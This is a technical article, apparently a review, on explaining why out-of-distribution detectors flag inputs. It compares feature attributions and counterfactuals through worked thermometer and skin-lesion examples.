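# Explaining out-of-distribution decisions: what attribution and counterfactual methods can and cannot show

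## What an out-of-distribution decision is, and what there is to explain

Out-of-distribution detection identifies inputs unlike a model's training data. A trained classifier returns an answer for any input of the right format, even if its training gave it no basis for judging that input. A detector is an added check that can withhold the answer. Research on explaining detectors' decisions is newer than research on detection itself, and it borrows most of its methods from work on explaining ordinary predictions.

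Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained neural networks to classify photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. They sorted a public collection by hand and trained only on the 25,266 images without rulers, colour charts or ink. They then tested out-of-distribution detectors on images that included 2,358 with ink annotations. Suppose one of these shows a brown lesion beside a stroke of purple ink. The classifier outputs "benign" with high confidence, but the detector's score exceeds a threshold, so the system withholds the prediction and refers the image to a doctor. There is reason for this caution, because purple ink lowered the classifiers' accuracy by about 20 percentage points. But the doctor sees only that the image was flagged and would like to know why.

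### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. The distribution is whatever determines how probable each possible input is, such as the patients, the cameras and the clinic's habits. Whether an input is OOD depends on the training set as well as the input. The purple stroke would not make an image OOD for a classifier trained on many inked lesions.

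Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, divide shifts into the usual two kinds. In a changed-conditions shift (covariate shift), the inputs look different but the right labels stay the same, as when a photograph becomes noisy or is replaced by a cartoon. The inked lesion is an example, because the ink doesn't change whether the lesion is malignant or benign. In a new-class shift (semantic shift), the input belongs to no class the model has learned, as when a classifier of cats and dogs is shown an airplane.

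Researchers also speak of near and far OOD inputs. For a network that has learned to recognize cats, a dog is near and a handwritten digit is far. Studies draw the boundary between the two differently, and "near" often just means hard to detect. Anthony and colleagues decline to fix an absolute line between ID and OOD because, they argue, anyone who could draw it would already have a perfect detector.

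Anomaly detection, a neighbouring field, uses a model of normal data to find unusual inputs, usually without class labels. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that the two fields use much the same methods under different names. One difference that matters for explanation, as Li and colleagues point out, is that an anomaly can be a rare member of the training distribution, such as an uncommon type of lesion, in which case no shift has taken place.

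### How a detector reaches its decision

Nearly every detector computes a novelty score s(x) for the input x and flags the input if s(x) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold. The engineer usually sets τ using only ID data, for example so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs. Below, a higher score means a more novel input, although many papers use the opposite sign.

Two common measures of detector quality, AUROC and FPR95, do not depend on why an input's score was high. AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs.

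The detectors differ in where the score comes from, and five sources cover most of what researchers try to explain.

**Maximum softmax probability.** A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, the logit fₖ(x). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, pₖ(x) = exp fₖ(x) / Σⱼ exp fⱼ(x). Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed treating low confidence as a sign of novelty:

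s(x) = 1 − maxₖ pₖ(x)

The absolute level of confidence is a poor guide to whether an input is out-of-distribution. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. But most real digits got even higher confidence, so the score separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%.

**Energy.** Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, compute the score from the logits directly:

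s(x) = −log Σₖ exp fₖ(x)

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 5, so the energy retains information about the logits' overall size that the softmax discards. In one example, a familiar photograph and an unfamiliar house number got almost the same softmax confidence, 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six OOD datasets, replacing softmax confidence with energy cut the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. Both scores still miss OOD inputs that produce confident logits, as *CORE* (2026) describes.

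**Mahalanobis distance.** This score uses the network's features, the activations z(x) of a hidden layer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector μₖ of each class and one covariance matrix C shared by all classes, then measure the distance to the nearest class:

s(x) = minₖ (z(x) − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z(x) − μₖ)

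The inverse covariance C⁻¹ rescales the distance so that a displacement counts for less along directions in which the training features vary more.

**Reconstruction error.** Here a separate model r learns to compress normal inputs and rebuild them, and the score is the size of what it gets wrong:

s(x) = ‖x − r(x)‖

The method assumes that the model will reconstruct new normal inputs well and abnormal ones badly. Salehi and colleagues note that this assumption easily fails, because even a perfect copy of a normal image can have a large error if it is shifted by a single pixel.

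**Density.** A generative model estimates how probable each input is under the training distribution, and the score is high where the density p(x) is low:

s(x) = −log p(x)

This looks like the most direct of the five approaches, but it can fail badly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and measured −log p(x) in bits per dimension. New photographs from the same set averaged 3.46. Images of house numbers, a kind of image absent from the training data, averaged 2.39, so they counted as more normal than the new CIFAR-10 photographs.

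The first three scores come from the classifier. Reconstruction and density scores generally come from a second, separately trained model, so an explanation of the classifier may concern a different network from the one used to flag the input.

### Feature attributions

A feature attribution takes a function F with a single numerical output and divides that output among the input's features. For an image, the features are pixels or patches, and the result is usually a heatmap. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, assume nothing about the inner structure of F, so F can be the score for "benign" or the novelty score s. Most methods measure contributions against a baseline x′, a reference input such as an all-black image. Choosing a suitable baseline for a novelty score is a separate problem.

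The simplest method, the **gradient** method, assigns feature i the derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable function that shows the method's weakness. F rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although only x could have raised the output.

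**Integrated gradients**, their remedy, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with baseline 0, the attribution comes to 1. The attributions always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. The method switches features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and records how much the output changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000! orders, so practical tools approximate the values. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best known of these tools. The user must also decide what a feature's absence means. One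 option replaces absent features with values from a reference set, regardless of the features still present, which can create combinations that never occur. Another averages over values that fit the features still present, which is harder to estimate. The two options agree only if the features are independent.

**LIME** makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by blanking out some patches, and runs F on each. It then fits a linear regression to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The regression coefficients are the attribution. They describe F in the neighbourhood that the alterations cover, so altering the input differently can yield different coefficients.

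**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) works backwards from the output. Each unit passes its share of the output down to the units that feed it, according to a fixed rule, until the whole amount has reached the input. The result depends on how the network is built, and Sundararajan and colleagues showed that two networks with identical outputs for every input can receive different attributions.

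Two respectable methods can disagree even on a function as simple as F = min(x₁, x₂). With the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the variable that limits the output. Shapley values give each variable one half, because whichever variable is changed first, the output changes only when the second one does. Both sets of attributions sum to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one of them "somewhat subjective". Methods also disagree at scale. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also warn against reading attributions as causal effects. An attribution divides up an output relative to a reference, and it supports a claim about what an intervention would do only under assumptions that researchers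 seldom state.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that receives a different decision. For the doctor, it might be the same photograph without the purple stroke, which the system no longer flags. A good counterfactual usually must change the decision, differ only slightly from the original input, and be plausible, meaning that it could pass for a real input.

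A small change is not necessarily a plausible one. Lee and colleagues add a slight perturbation to every input, using the gradient to make the detector score it as more in-distribution, because this separates ID from OOD inputs better in practice. With house numbers as the OOD data, it raised the share of OOD inputs detected from 55% to 92%. A perturbation like this could move an image across the threshold without removing anything a person would recognise as strange. The plausibility requirement is meant to exclude such changes.

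A counterfactual explanation must also specify which decision it changes. A counterfactual for the classifier turns "benign" into "malignant", while one for the detector turns "flagged" into "accepted". *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) connects the two by using the distance between an input and its counterfactuals as the OOD score, a stand-in for distance to the decision boundaries. It then offers the same counterfactuals as the explanation of the flag.

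### Four questions in one "why"

When the doctor asks why the image has a flag, the question can mean at least four things:

- Why did the classifier assign this class to this input?
- Why was the detector's score high?
- What about the input differs from the training data?
- What in the world caused the difference?

The difference between a classifier's label and a detector's score is easiest to see among images that share a label. *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) shows a set of images that one classifier labelled "Dolphin". An energy detector accepted some of them and flagged others. The shared features that led to the label cannot explain why the detector treated the images differently. The label and the score are most closely linked when the detector uses maximum softmax probability, because the gradient of the novelty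 score is then the gradient of the winning class's probability with its sign reversed. A detector based on a separate reconstruction model has no such link to the classifier.

A high score need not correspond to any difference from the training data. Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on classifiers instead measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training set, or whether its class is uncertain. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand classes, contain objects of several classes. A classifier is rightly unsure about them, so uncertainty-based scores are high even though the photographs come from the training distribution. The scores separate them from truly new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. "It contains two objects" may faithfully explain such a flag, in that it identifies what the detector used, but the question "what is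 new here?" has no answer. New inputs can also receive scores much like those of familiar ones. In a network that had learned airplanes, cats and trucks, the features of dogs overlapped so heavily with those of cats that Mahalanobis distance detected dogs barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.537.

Density scores leave this gap even when the model is perfect. Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional case in which the training data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and the OOD data follow an equally wide one centred on 2. The points 3 and −3 have the same density under the training curve, and so the same novelty score. But the OOD density is about 55 times the training density at 3, and about 1/3,000 of it at −3. An explanation of the score would treat the two points alike, although only 3 is good evidence of a shift.

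The real-world cause of the shift is even harder to identify. A dark streak on a lesion photograph could be a surgeon's pen mark, which calls for retraining with inked images, a hair, which calls for retaking the picture, or a scratch on the lens, which calls for replacing the camera. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2025) found that standard scores separated several kinds of OOD data from CIFAR-10 well, but that the scores of the different kinds overlapped heavily with one another. They also proved that, under mild conditions, distinct distributions can produce exactly the same distribution of scores, so the kind of shift cannot be read from the score alone. An explanation that also uses the input and the detector's internals might do better, though neither of those contains the history of the photograph.

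An explanation can therefore answer one question correctly and another wrongly. Suppose the doctor receives a heatmap that highlights the purple stroke. It correctly shows how the photograph differs from the training images, but it may be wrong as an explanation of "benign" if the classifier relied on the lesion's even border. It may also be wrong as an explanation of the flag. Anthony and colleagues found that most detectors they tested were worse at catching ink whose colour differs from the lesion's, so an odd patch of skin might have contributed more to the high score than the purple stroke did. If so, the detector would still flag a photograph retaken without the ink.

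## What formal arguments establish

Explanation methods can give different reasons for the same flag even when the detector is fully known. Two thermometers in one room are enough to show this. Each thermometer's readings are rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The two sets of readings have a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together, and familiar pairs of readings follow a two-dimensional bell curve. Today the first thermometer reads 2 and the second reads 0.

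The detector uses the Mahalanobis score, the squared distance from the mean after allowing for the correlation. The covariance matrix C has ones on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, and inverting it gives

s(x) = (x₁² − 1.8x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.19

At (2, 0) only the first term remains, so the score is 4/0.19 = 21.05. This exceeds the threshold of 9.21, which 99% of familiar pairs stay below, so the detector flags the input.

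Neither reading is unusual on its own. About one familiar reading in 22 is at least as far from the mean as 2, and 0 is the most common reading. But when the first thermometer reads 2, the second averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 with a standard deviation of √0.19, or 0.44, so today's 0 is more than four standard deviations too low. We could equally well start from the second thermometer. When it reads 0, the first averages 0 with the same standard deviation, so today's 2 is more than four standard deviations too high.

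The same score can be written in terms of the sum and the difference of the readings:

s(x) = (x₁ + x₂)²/3.8 + (x₁ − x₂)²/0.2

At (2, 0) the sum contributes 1.05 and the difference contributes 20, so nearly all the novelty comes from the disagreement between the thermometers, which depends on both readings. A feature attribution has to divide those 20 points between the two thermometers, but the formula for s doesn't specify how.

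### The value that stands in for a feature

Integrated gradients needs a baseline, and the mean, (0, 0), seems a natural choice. On the straight line from the baseline to the input, the point at fraction α is (2α, 0), where the derivative with respect to x₁ is 4α/0.19. This derivative averages 2/0.19 over the line, and multiplying by the first feature's displacement of 2 gives that feature an attribution of 21.05. The second feature's displacement is 0, so its attribution is 0 whatever its derivative.

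The plain gradient at the input, by contrast, is 21.05 for the first feature and −18.95 for the second, so raising the second reading would lower the score almost as fast as lowering the first would. Integrated gradients loses this information when it multiplies by zero.

Shapley values require a score for every subset of features, so each absent feature must be given a value. The scores below use two rules, one that sets an absent feature to its mean and one that sets it to its most likely value given the feature that is present. Under the second rule, if the first reading is 2, an absent second reading is set to 1.8.

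| Features present | Score, absent feature at its mean | Score, absent feature at its likeliest value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 21.05 | 4 |
| Second only | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 21.05 | 21.05 |

Two features can be added in only two orders. Under the mean rule, adding the first feature raises the score by 21.05 in either order and adding the second never changes it, so the Shapley values are again (21.05, 0). Under the likeliest-value rule, the first feature adds 4 if it is added first and 21.05 if it is added second, an average of 12.5. The second feature adds nothing if it is added first and 17.05 if it is added second, an average of 8.5. Changing the rule therefore raises the second thermometer's share from nothing to 40%, even though the detector and the input stay the same.

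The agreement between integrated gradients and the first set of Shapley values might look like confirmation. It is an algebraic identity. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, proved that for this score, with absent features at their means μ, the Shapley value of feature k is

φₖ = (xₖ − μₖ) Σⱼ ωₖⱼ (xⱼ − μⱼ)

where ωₖⱼ is an entry of C⁻¹. The result is useful because it replaces a sum over exponentially many subsets with a sum over the features. Integrated gradients from the mean leads to the same expression, since the gradient of a quadratic score grows in proportion to the distance travelled and so averages half its final value.

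Because of the first factor in the formula, a feature that sits exactly at its mean always gets zero, however badly that value fits the other features. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser also derive an index for the interaction between two features, 2(xⱼ − μⱼ)(xₖ − μₖ)ωⱼₖ, but it is also zero at (2, 0), so it does not reflect the novel combination there. At (1, −1), where the thermometer readings differ by the same amount and the score is 20, each feature gets 10 and the interaction is 9.5.

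Setting a thermometer to its mean gives it an average reading rather than removing it, and an average reading is anomalous when the first reading is 2. A different baseline can reverse the result completely. The pair (2, 1.8) is also familiar, with a score of 4. Integrated gradients from that baseline to (2, 0) changes only the second reading, so the attributions are (0, 17.05).

Reconstruction scores also involve this choice, even though the total squared error is already a sum over features. Suppose a model compresses each pair of readings to their average and rebuilds both from it. It turns (2, 0) into (1, 1), so each thermometer has a squared error of 1. This third division of the blame is even, and it would stay even if one thermometer had worked perfectly. Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, warn that normal features can have large reconstruction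 errors because features that usually accompany them are anomalous.

### Which thermometer is broken?

The room's owner may care more about which thermometer to replace than about how to divide the 21.05 points. The pair (2, 0) could be (0, 0) changed by a fault in the first thermometer, or (2, 1.8) changed by a fault in the second. Deciding between them requires assumptions about faults. Suppose both thermometers are equally likely to fail, and a broken one is equally likely to show any value in its range. Then the first is probably broken, because the working thermometer's reading comes from the bell curve, where 0 is 7.4 times as probable as 2. But if broken thermometers always show 0, only the second can be broken.

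No attribution of s contains this information, because s describes how the thermometers behave when they work properly. Takeishi and Kawahara accept this limit. They hold that locating an anomaly rigorously requires a physical or causal model of the system, and that attributing the score is a more modest task that may supply clues.

Those clues can mislead predictably. In *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025) studied Shapley values as a test for faulty or attacked sensors. They score each subset of sensors by the negative log density of its readings. For the thermometers, this score gives the same Shapley values as the likeliest-value rule, apart from a factor of one half and an added constant. The test flags a sensor as faulty if its Shapley value exceeds a threshold.

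Blum and colleagues proved that when the sensors are statistically independent, the test makes exactly the same decisions as one based on each sensor's own negative log density. The Shapley calculation, whose computation time grows exponentially with the number of sensors, then adds nothing. For dependent sensors, they simulated pairs of readings with a correlation of 0.8 and added a constant to the second reading only. As the constant grew, the probability that the test declared the unaltered first sensor faulty approached one.

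In the thermometer example, only the second reading is unusual at (0, 2), yet the likeliest-value rule gives the first thermometer an attribution of 8.5 and the second 12.5. At (0, 4) the values are 34 and 50. Both grow with the square of the error, so the working thermometer's attribution eventually exceeds any fixed threshold. Ranking the two values would still identify the faulty thermometer, but a user who treats a large attribution as proof that the feature itself is abnormal would wrongly flag the working one too.

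The simpler test, which scores each sensor alone, did not have this problem, because the second sensor doesn't affect the first one's score. But it detects a fault only when the fault makes a reading extreme in itself, as adding a large constant does. At (2, 0), the thermometers' individual scores are 4 and 0. Both are below 6.63, the 99% threshold for a single reading, so this test would flag neither.

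### Several changes that remove the flag

A counterfactual appears to avoid the division problem, since it only has to get the score below 9.21. With the second reading fixed at 0, the score is x₁²/0.19, which equals the threshold at x₁ = 1.32. With the first reading fixed at 2, the equation becomes

x₂² − 3.6x₂ + 4 = 9.21 × 0.19

and its smaller solution, rounded up, is x₂ = 0.81. The detector would therefore have accepted the input if the first thermometer had read 1.32, and also if the second had read 0.81. Both statements are true, and anyone can check them by running the detector. One makes the first reading sound too high and the other makes the second sound too low.

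Which change is smallest depends on how size is measured. If only one reading may change, lowering the first is the smaller change, at 0.68 against 0.81 for the second. If both may change and size means straight-line distance, the nearest accepted point is about (1.61, 0.33), which splits the correction almost evenly between the two readings. If size means Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to changes in directions where familiar data vary little, the nearest accepted point is (1.32, 0), which again changes only the first thermometer's reading.

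The explanation also depends on the target score. A pair that just passes the threshold is still stranger than about 99% of familiar pairs, so a user might reasonably ask for a counterfactual with a typical score, such as the median, 1.39. Lowering the first reading to 0.51 gives that score. Changing the second alone cannot, because the score is at least 4 while the first reading is 2. Asking for a more typical score is therefore enough to remove the second thermometer from the explanation.

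Which changes a counterfactual may make depends partly on what is practical. A doctor cannot change a patient's age but can ask for another photograph. Programs that generate counterfactual images add further restrictions, because they are limited to the kinds of images they have learned to produce. A single counterfactual does not show which changes were allowed, and showing several would help. For example, someone who learns that either lowering the first reading or raising the second would have changed the decision can infer that the problem is the disagreement between the readings, which neither counterfactual shows alone.

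### Attributions that ignore the deviation

The results so far assume that the novelty score is the function being explained. Many applications instead explain the model's prediction and treat the result as an account of the anomaly. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023) proved that this cannot work in an important regression setting, where a model predicts a quantity f(x), such as a building's energy use, and an observation y is far from the prediction. An engineer wants to know which inputs are responsible for the deviation f(x) − y.

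Their theorems state that integrated gradients, Shapley values and LIME are "deviation-agnostic". For a given input x, these methods return the same attributions whatever y was, even if the engineer applies them to f(x) − y instead of f(x). The proofs are short:

- **Integrated gradients** uses only derivatives with respect to the inputs, and the derivative of f(x) − y with respect to xᵢ is the derivative of f(x). Subtracting a constant does not change a slope.
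- **Shapley values** use differences between the values of subsets. Subtracting y lowers the value of every subset by the same amount, so y cancels from each difference.
- **LIME** fits a linear regression to the model's outputs near x. Subtracting y from every output lowers the intercept by y and leaves the coefficients as they were. LIME's usual penalty on large coefficients makes no difference, because it does not apply to the intercept.

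For example, a model might predict the second thermometer's reading from the first, using f(x₁) = 0.9x₁. At x₁ = 2 it predicts 1.8, and integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 assigns 1.8 to the first reading. This attribution is the same whether the observed second reading is 1.8, which is normal, or 0, which is a gross anomaly, because it measures how much the prediction rises between the baseline and the input.

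As an alternative, Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation*, had proposed looking for a correction δ to the input that would make the observed output as likely as possible. The correction to each feature is its attribution. If prediction errors follow a bell curve with variance σ², likelihood compensation minimises

[y − f(x + δ)]²/(2σ²) + ½λ‖δ‖² + ν‖δ‖₁

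The first term is small when the corrected input predicts y well. The second keeps the correction small overall. The third penalises the sum of the absolute corrections, which sets small ones to exactly zero, so the explanation includes few features. The user chooses the weights λ and ν.

For an observed reading of 0, the correction without penalties is −2, because the prediction from a first reading of 0 would have matched it exactly. With λ = 0.5 and ν = 0.1, the weights that Idé and Abe used for Boston house-price data, the correction is −1.77. For an observed reading of 1.8, it is zero. The method therefore responds to the deviation. Its output is a counterfactual presented as an attribution, in units that an engineer can interpret. A correction of −1.77 means that the first reading was about 1.8 too high given the second.

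In a test on a wave-shaped function, Idé and Abe gave two cases the same input and opposite observed outputs, +1 and −1. Only likelihood compensation distinguished them. On real data, the methods differed less than the theorem might suggest. For the five strongest outliers in each of three datasets, the top quarter of features under LIME, integrated gradients and Shapley values overlapped by 67% to 100% with the top quarter under likelihood compensation. The signs were less consistent. On California house prices, LIME's signs were compatible with those of likelihood compensation for only 48% of the features.

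The two approaches overlap because a feature that barely affects f has a small gradient and is also useless as a correction, so both give it almost no weight. One anomalous Californian district had unusually large households, but every method that used the model gave household size almost no weight because it hardly affected predicted prices. A regression anomaly differs in this respect from an OOD input. A detector of unfamiliar inputs might well flag the district for its household size alone, even if its house prices matched the predictions exactly.

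### What the theorem leaves open

The proofs rely on y entering f(x) − y only as a subtracted constant, so they don't apply to the squared deviation. The derivative of (f(x) − y)² with respect to xᵢ is 2(f(x) − y) times the derivative of f, so the deviation scales every gradient. In the thermometer example, integrated gradients of the squared deviation assigns +3.24 to the first reading when y is 0, because moving x₁ from 0 to 2 makes an exactly correct prediction wrong. When y is 1.8, it assigns −3.24, because the same move makes a wrong prediction exactly correct.

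A negative log-likelihood behaves in the same way, because for normally distributed errors it equals the squared deviation divided by 2σ², plus a constant. Idé and Abe use this score to decide whether an observation is anomalous, but they applied the competing methods only to f(x) − y. Their theorem is a sound objection to explaining an anomaly through the prediction, but does not apply to attributions of the anomaly score itself.

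An OOD detector usually has no observed y, because its score depends on the input alone. Likelihood compensation can be adapted to this case by maximising the density of the corrected input, but the problem of dividing the blame remains. In the thermometer example, the share of the fault assigned to the second thermometer depends on λ, a weight meant only to keep the correction small. With no penalty, the best correction to (2, 0) moves it to the mean and changes only the first reading, by −2. With λ = 1 and ν = 0, the correction changes the first reading by −1.25 and the second by +0.56. With λ = 10, the changes are −0.55 and +0.45.

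### Shapley values designed for anomaly scores

Takeishi and Kawahara had already worked out how to attribute the anomaly score directly. They keep the Shapley formula but change the characteristic function, which assigns a value to each subset of features. The two usual ways to fill in absent features do not suit anomalies well. A single training mean cannot serve every case, because a good reference depends on the input and on which features are present. Averaging over data that fit the present features requires an estimate of what normally accompanies them, and if one of them is anomalous, the training data contain few or no such cases.

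Their replacement lets the score choose the missing values. For a set S of present features,

v(S) = min s(x′), over all x′ near x that agree with x on S

v(S) is the lowest score that can be reached by changing only the absent features. If that score is still high, the features in S are enough to make the input strange, whatever values the absent features take. A minimum therefore fits the question about a flag better than a mean does. In the thermometer example, if the search can go far enough, the minimum is at the most likely value of the absent reading, so this method gives the attributions (12.5, 8.5) worked out above.

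Choosing how near an absent reading must stay brings back some arbitrariness. If it may move by at most 1, the four scores in the earlier table become 1, 7.4, 5.3 and 21.05, and the attributions are 11.1 and 9.0. The computation adds more arbitrariness, because a separate search for every subset is impractical with many features. Takeishi and Kawahara instead search once with no features present and once for each feature present alone, then average those solutions to fill in larger subsets. Without a penalty on distance, this shortcut changes the thermometers' attributions from (12.5, 8.5) to (14.7, 6.4). Their practical version includes a penalty that divides each change by the feature's own squared value, so it is undefined for the second thermometer, whose reading is 0.

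Experiments suggest that the idea often helps but sometimes hurts. Takeishi and Kawahara altered one feature in normal records and measured how high each method ranked it. A method scores 1 if it always ranks that feature first and 0.5 if it always ranks it second. With a density detector on a dataset of 166 features, their method scored 0.95 and integrated gradients from the training mean scored 0.32. With the same type of detector on network intrusion records, their method scored 0.56, while scoring each feature alone reached 0.87. They suspect that the simpler method did well because they had altered features without regard to the others, which tends to produce values that are unusual on their own. The thermometer readings at (2, 0) are instead unusual in relation to each other.

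### Masking a feature can create novelty

*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) examines LIME, occlusion and RISE, which explain an image classifier's output by covering parts of the image. Occlusion slides a patch across the image and records how much the class probability falls. RISE averages many random masks, weighting each by the class probability the classifier assigns to the masked image. All three methods query the classifier on images with grey or missing regions that were absent from its training data. The classifier may make confident errors on such images, and those errors then affect the heatmap.

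Qiu and colleagues' remedy is to multiply each class probability by an inlier score, a second network's estimate of how closely the masked image still resembles the training data. The evidence that this improves RISE heatmaps is mixed. A common test deletes the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest and measures how quickly the classifier's confidence falls. On this test, the corrected heatmaps did 1% to 3% better on ImageNet, but 13% and 29% worse for two classifiers on a smaller dataset with 20 classes. They did better on the smaller dataset, by 31% and 18%, only when Qiu and colleagues also added the inlier score to the test, and that version of the test assumes the correction is right.

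Masking part of an image can make the image novel, a side effect that distorts the measurement for a classifier but changes the very property a detector is meant to measure. A classifier can in principle ignore a black square that resembles neither a malignant lesion nor a benign one, but a good detector should respond to it. Covering the purple ink on a lesion photograph with a black square therefore removes one unfamiliar thing and adds another, and the detector's new score reflects both. If the score stays high, the ink may have been irrelevant, or it may have been the whole cause and the square has taken its place.

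In the thermometer example, masking either reading can make an ordinary input look novel. The pair (2, 1.8) is familiar, with a score of 4. Replacing the second reading with its mean gives (2, 0), the example's flagged input. Replacing the first reading instead gives (0, 1.8), which scores 17.05 and is also over the threshold.

Replacing absent features with real values from a reference set, as common SHAP tools do, can still produce abnormal inputs, because each borrowed reading is normal but comes from another day. Pairing a first reading from one day with a second reading from another gives an average score of 2/0.19 = 10.5, already above the threshold. For the flagged input, keeping the first reading at 2 and borrowing the second gives an average score of 26.3, higher than the input's own score of 21.05. The resulting Shapley values are 20.05 for the first thermometer and −1 for the second.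 Taken literally, the −1 means that the second reading made the input slightly more normal, although it was 1.8 below what the first one implied.

The remedy for classifiers does not carry over to novelty detectors. Qiu and colleagues set the inlier score to 1 for the original image and 0 for a completely grey one. This assumes that the image being explained is familiar, which is false when a detector has rightly flagged it. Correcting a novelty score for novelty is also circular, because the correction suppresses the response that the explanation is about.

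A better approach is to fill the gap with something plausible, as the likeliest-value rule does for two thermometers. For photographs, this requires a model that can draw ordinary skin where the ink was. Qiu and colleagues object that a picture can look convincing without coming from the training distribution. A model trained on ordinary lesions would also have to complete an image whose remaining parts may be unlike its training data. Anyone using such a model has to show that the filled-in region does not itself raise the detector's score, for instance by inserting the same kind of patch into familiar images and checking that their scores stay low.

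### Accepted without becoming normal

Counterfactuals have a related weakness: a small change can bring the score below the threshold without affecting whatever made the input strange.

With two thermometers, this is unlikely to go wrong, because every adjustment visibly changes a reading. In an image, the adjustments can be too small to see. Suppose a neural network computes the two features from a photograph, where the second is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, half with weight +0.01 and half with weight −0.01, and the first depends on other pixels. Raising the second feature by 0.81 is enough to remove the flag. Changing each of the 10,000 pixels by 0.0081 in the direction of its weight achieves this, since 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.0081 = 0.81. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1 with 255 steps, that is about two steps per pixel. The photograph would look the same, and any ink would still be in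 it.

This change meets the formal definition because it reverses the decision and is very small. It also shows that many imperceptible adjustments can add up to a large movement in the detector's features, but it does not explain what was unusual about the photograph. Requiring a lower score does little to rule out such changes, since raising the second feature all the way to 1.8, its most likely value, takes fewer than five brightness steps per pixel.

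The plausibility requirement should exclude such cases, but it is hard to apply to a novelty detector. The most readily available measure of whether an image could be a normal input is the detector's own score, and the altered image was constructed to score as normal. A second model of normal images would be a more independent check, but it would make errors of its own. For example, the density model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on animals and vehicles would have accepted images of house numbers as normal.

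Idé and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to the search that rules out corrections the user knows to be unrealistic. This is feasible for a dozen sensor readings with known physical limits but much harder for pixels. Idé and Abe also distinguish their method, likelihood compensation, from adversarial training, in which an algorithm looks for small changes that make a normal input as damaging as possible. Likelihood compensation instead moves an anomalous input towards a normal one, and its changes need not be invisible. But an attacker who wants a detector to accept a strange input also moves it towards a normal one. The attacker and the explainer can be solving the same minimisation problem, so a low final score does not show which of them produced the image.

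## Experiments that apply a classifier's explanations to novel inputs

When an image is flagged as unfamiliar, the doctor may already have a heatmap for "benign" on the screen. If heatmaps looked wrong on unfamiliar images, they would serve as a second warning and might show what was unfamiliar. Experiments on this idea seem to contradict each other. Heatmaps for unfamiliar images can look much like those for familiar ones, yet several detectors accurately recognise unfamiliar images from the same kinds of explanation.

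### Pictures of clothing in the wrong networks

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) reports an early test with Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The researchers used 15 attribution methods to explain how four networks classified 190 of the pictures. One network was trained on clothing and the other three on handwritten digits, birds and dogs, and ImageNet respectively, so the pictures were novel inputs only for those three.

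They compared each mismatched map with the clothing network's map of the same picture. Structural similarity measures how alike two images look, and identical images score 1. Rank correlation measures how closely two maps agree on the order of the pixels by importance, with 1 for the same order and 0 for unrelated orders. Each cell below lists results for the digit, bird-and-dog and ImageNet networks, in that order.

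| Method | Structural similarity | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70, 0.70, 0.57 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69, 0.70, 0.67 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| LIME | 0.46, 0.72, 0.50 | −0.01, 0.18, 0.01 |
| VarGrad | 0.92, 0.93, 0.87 | 0.37, 0.25, 0.03 |
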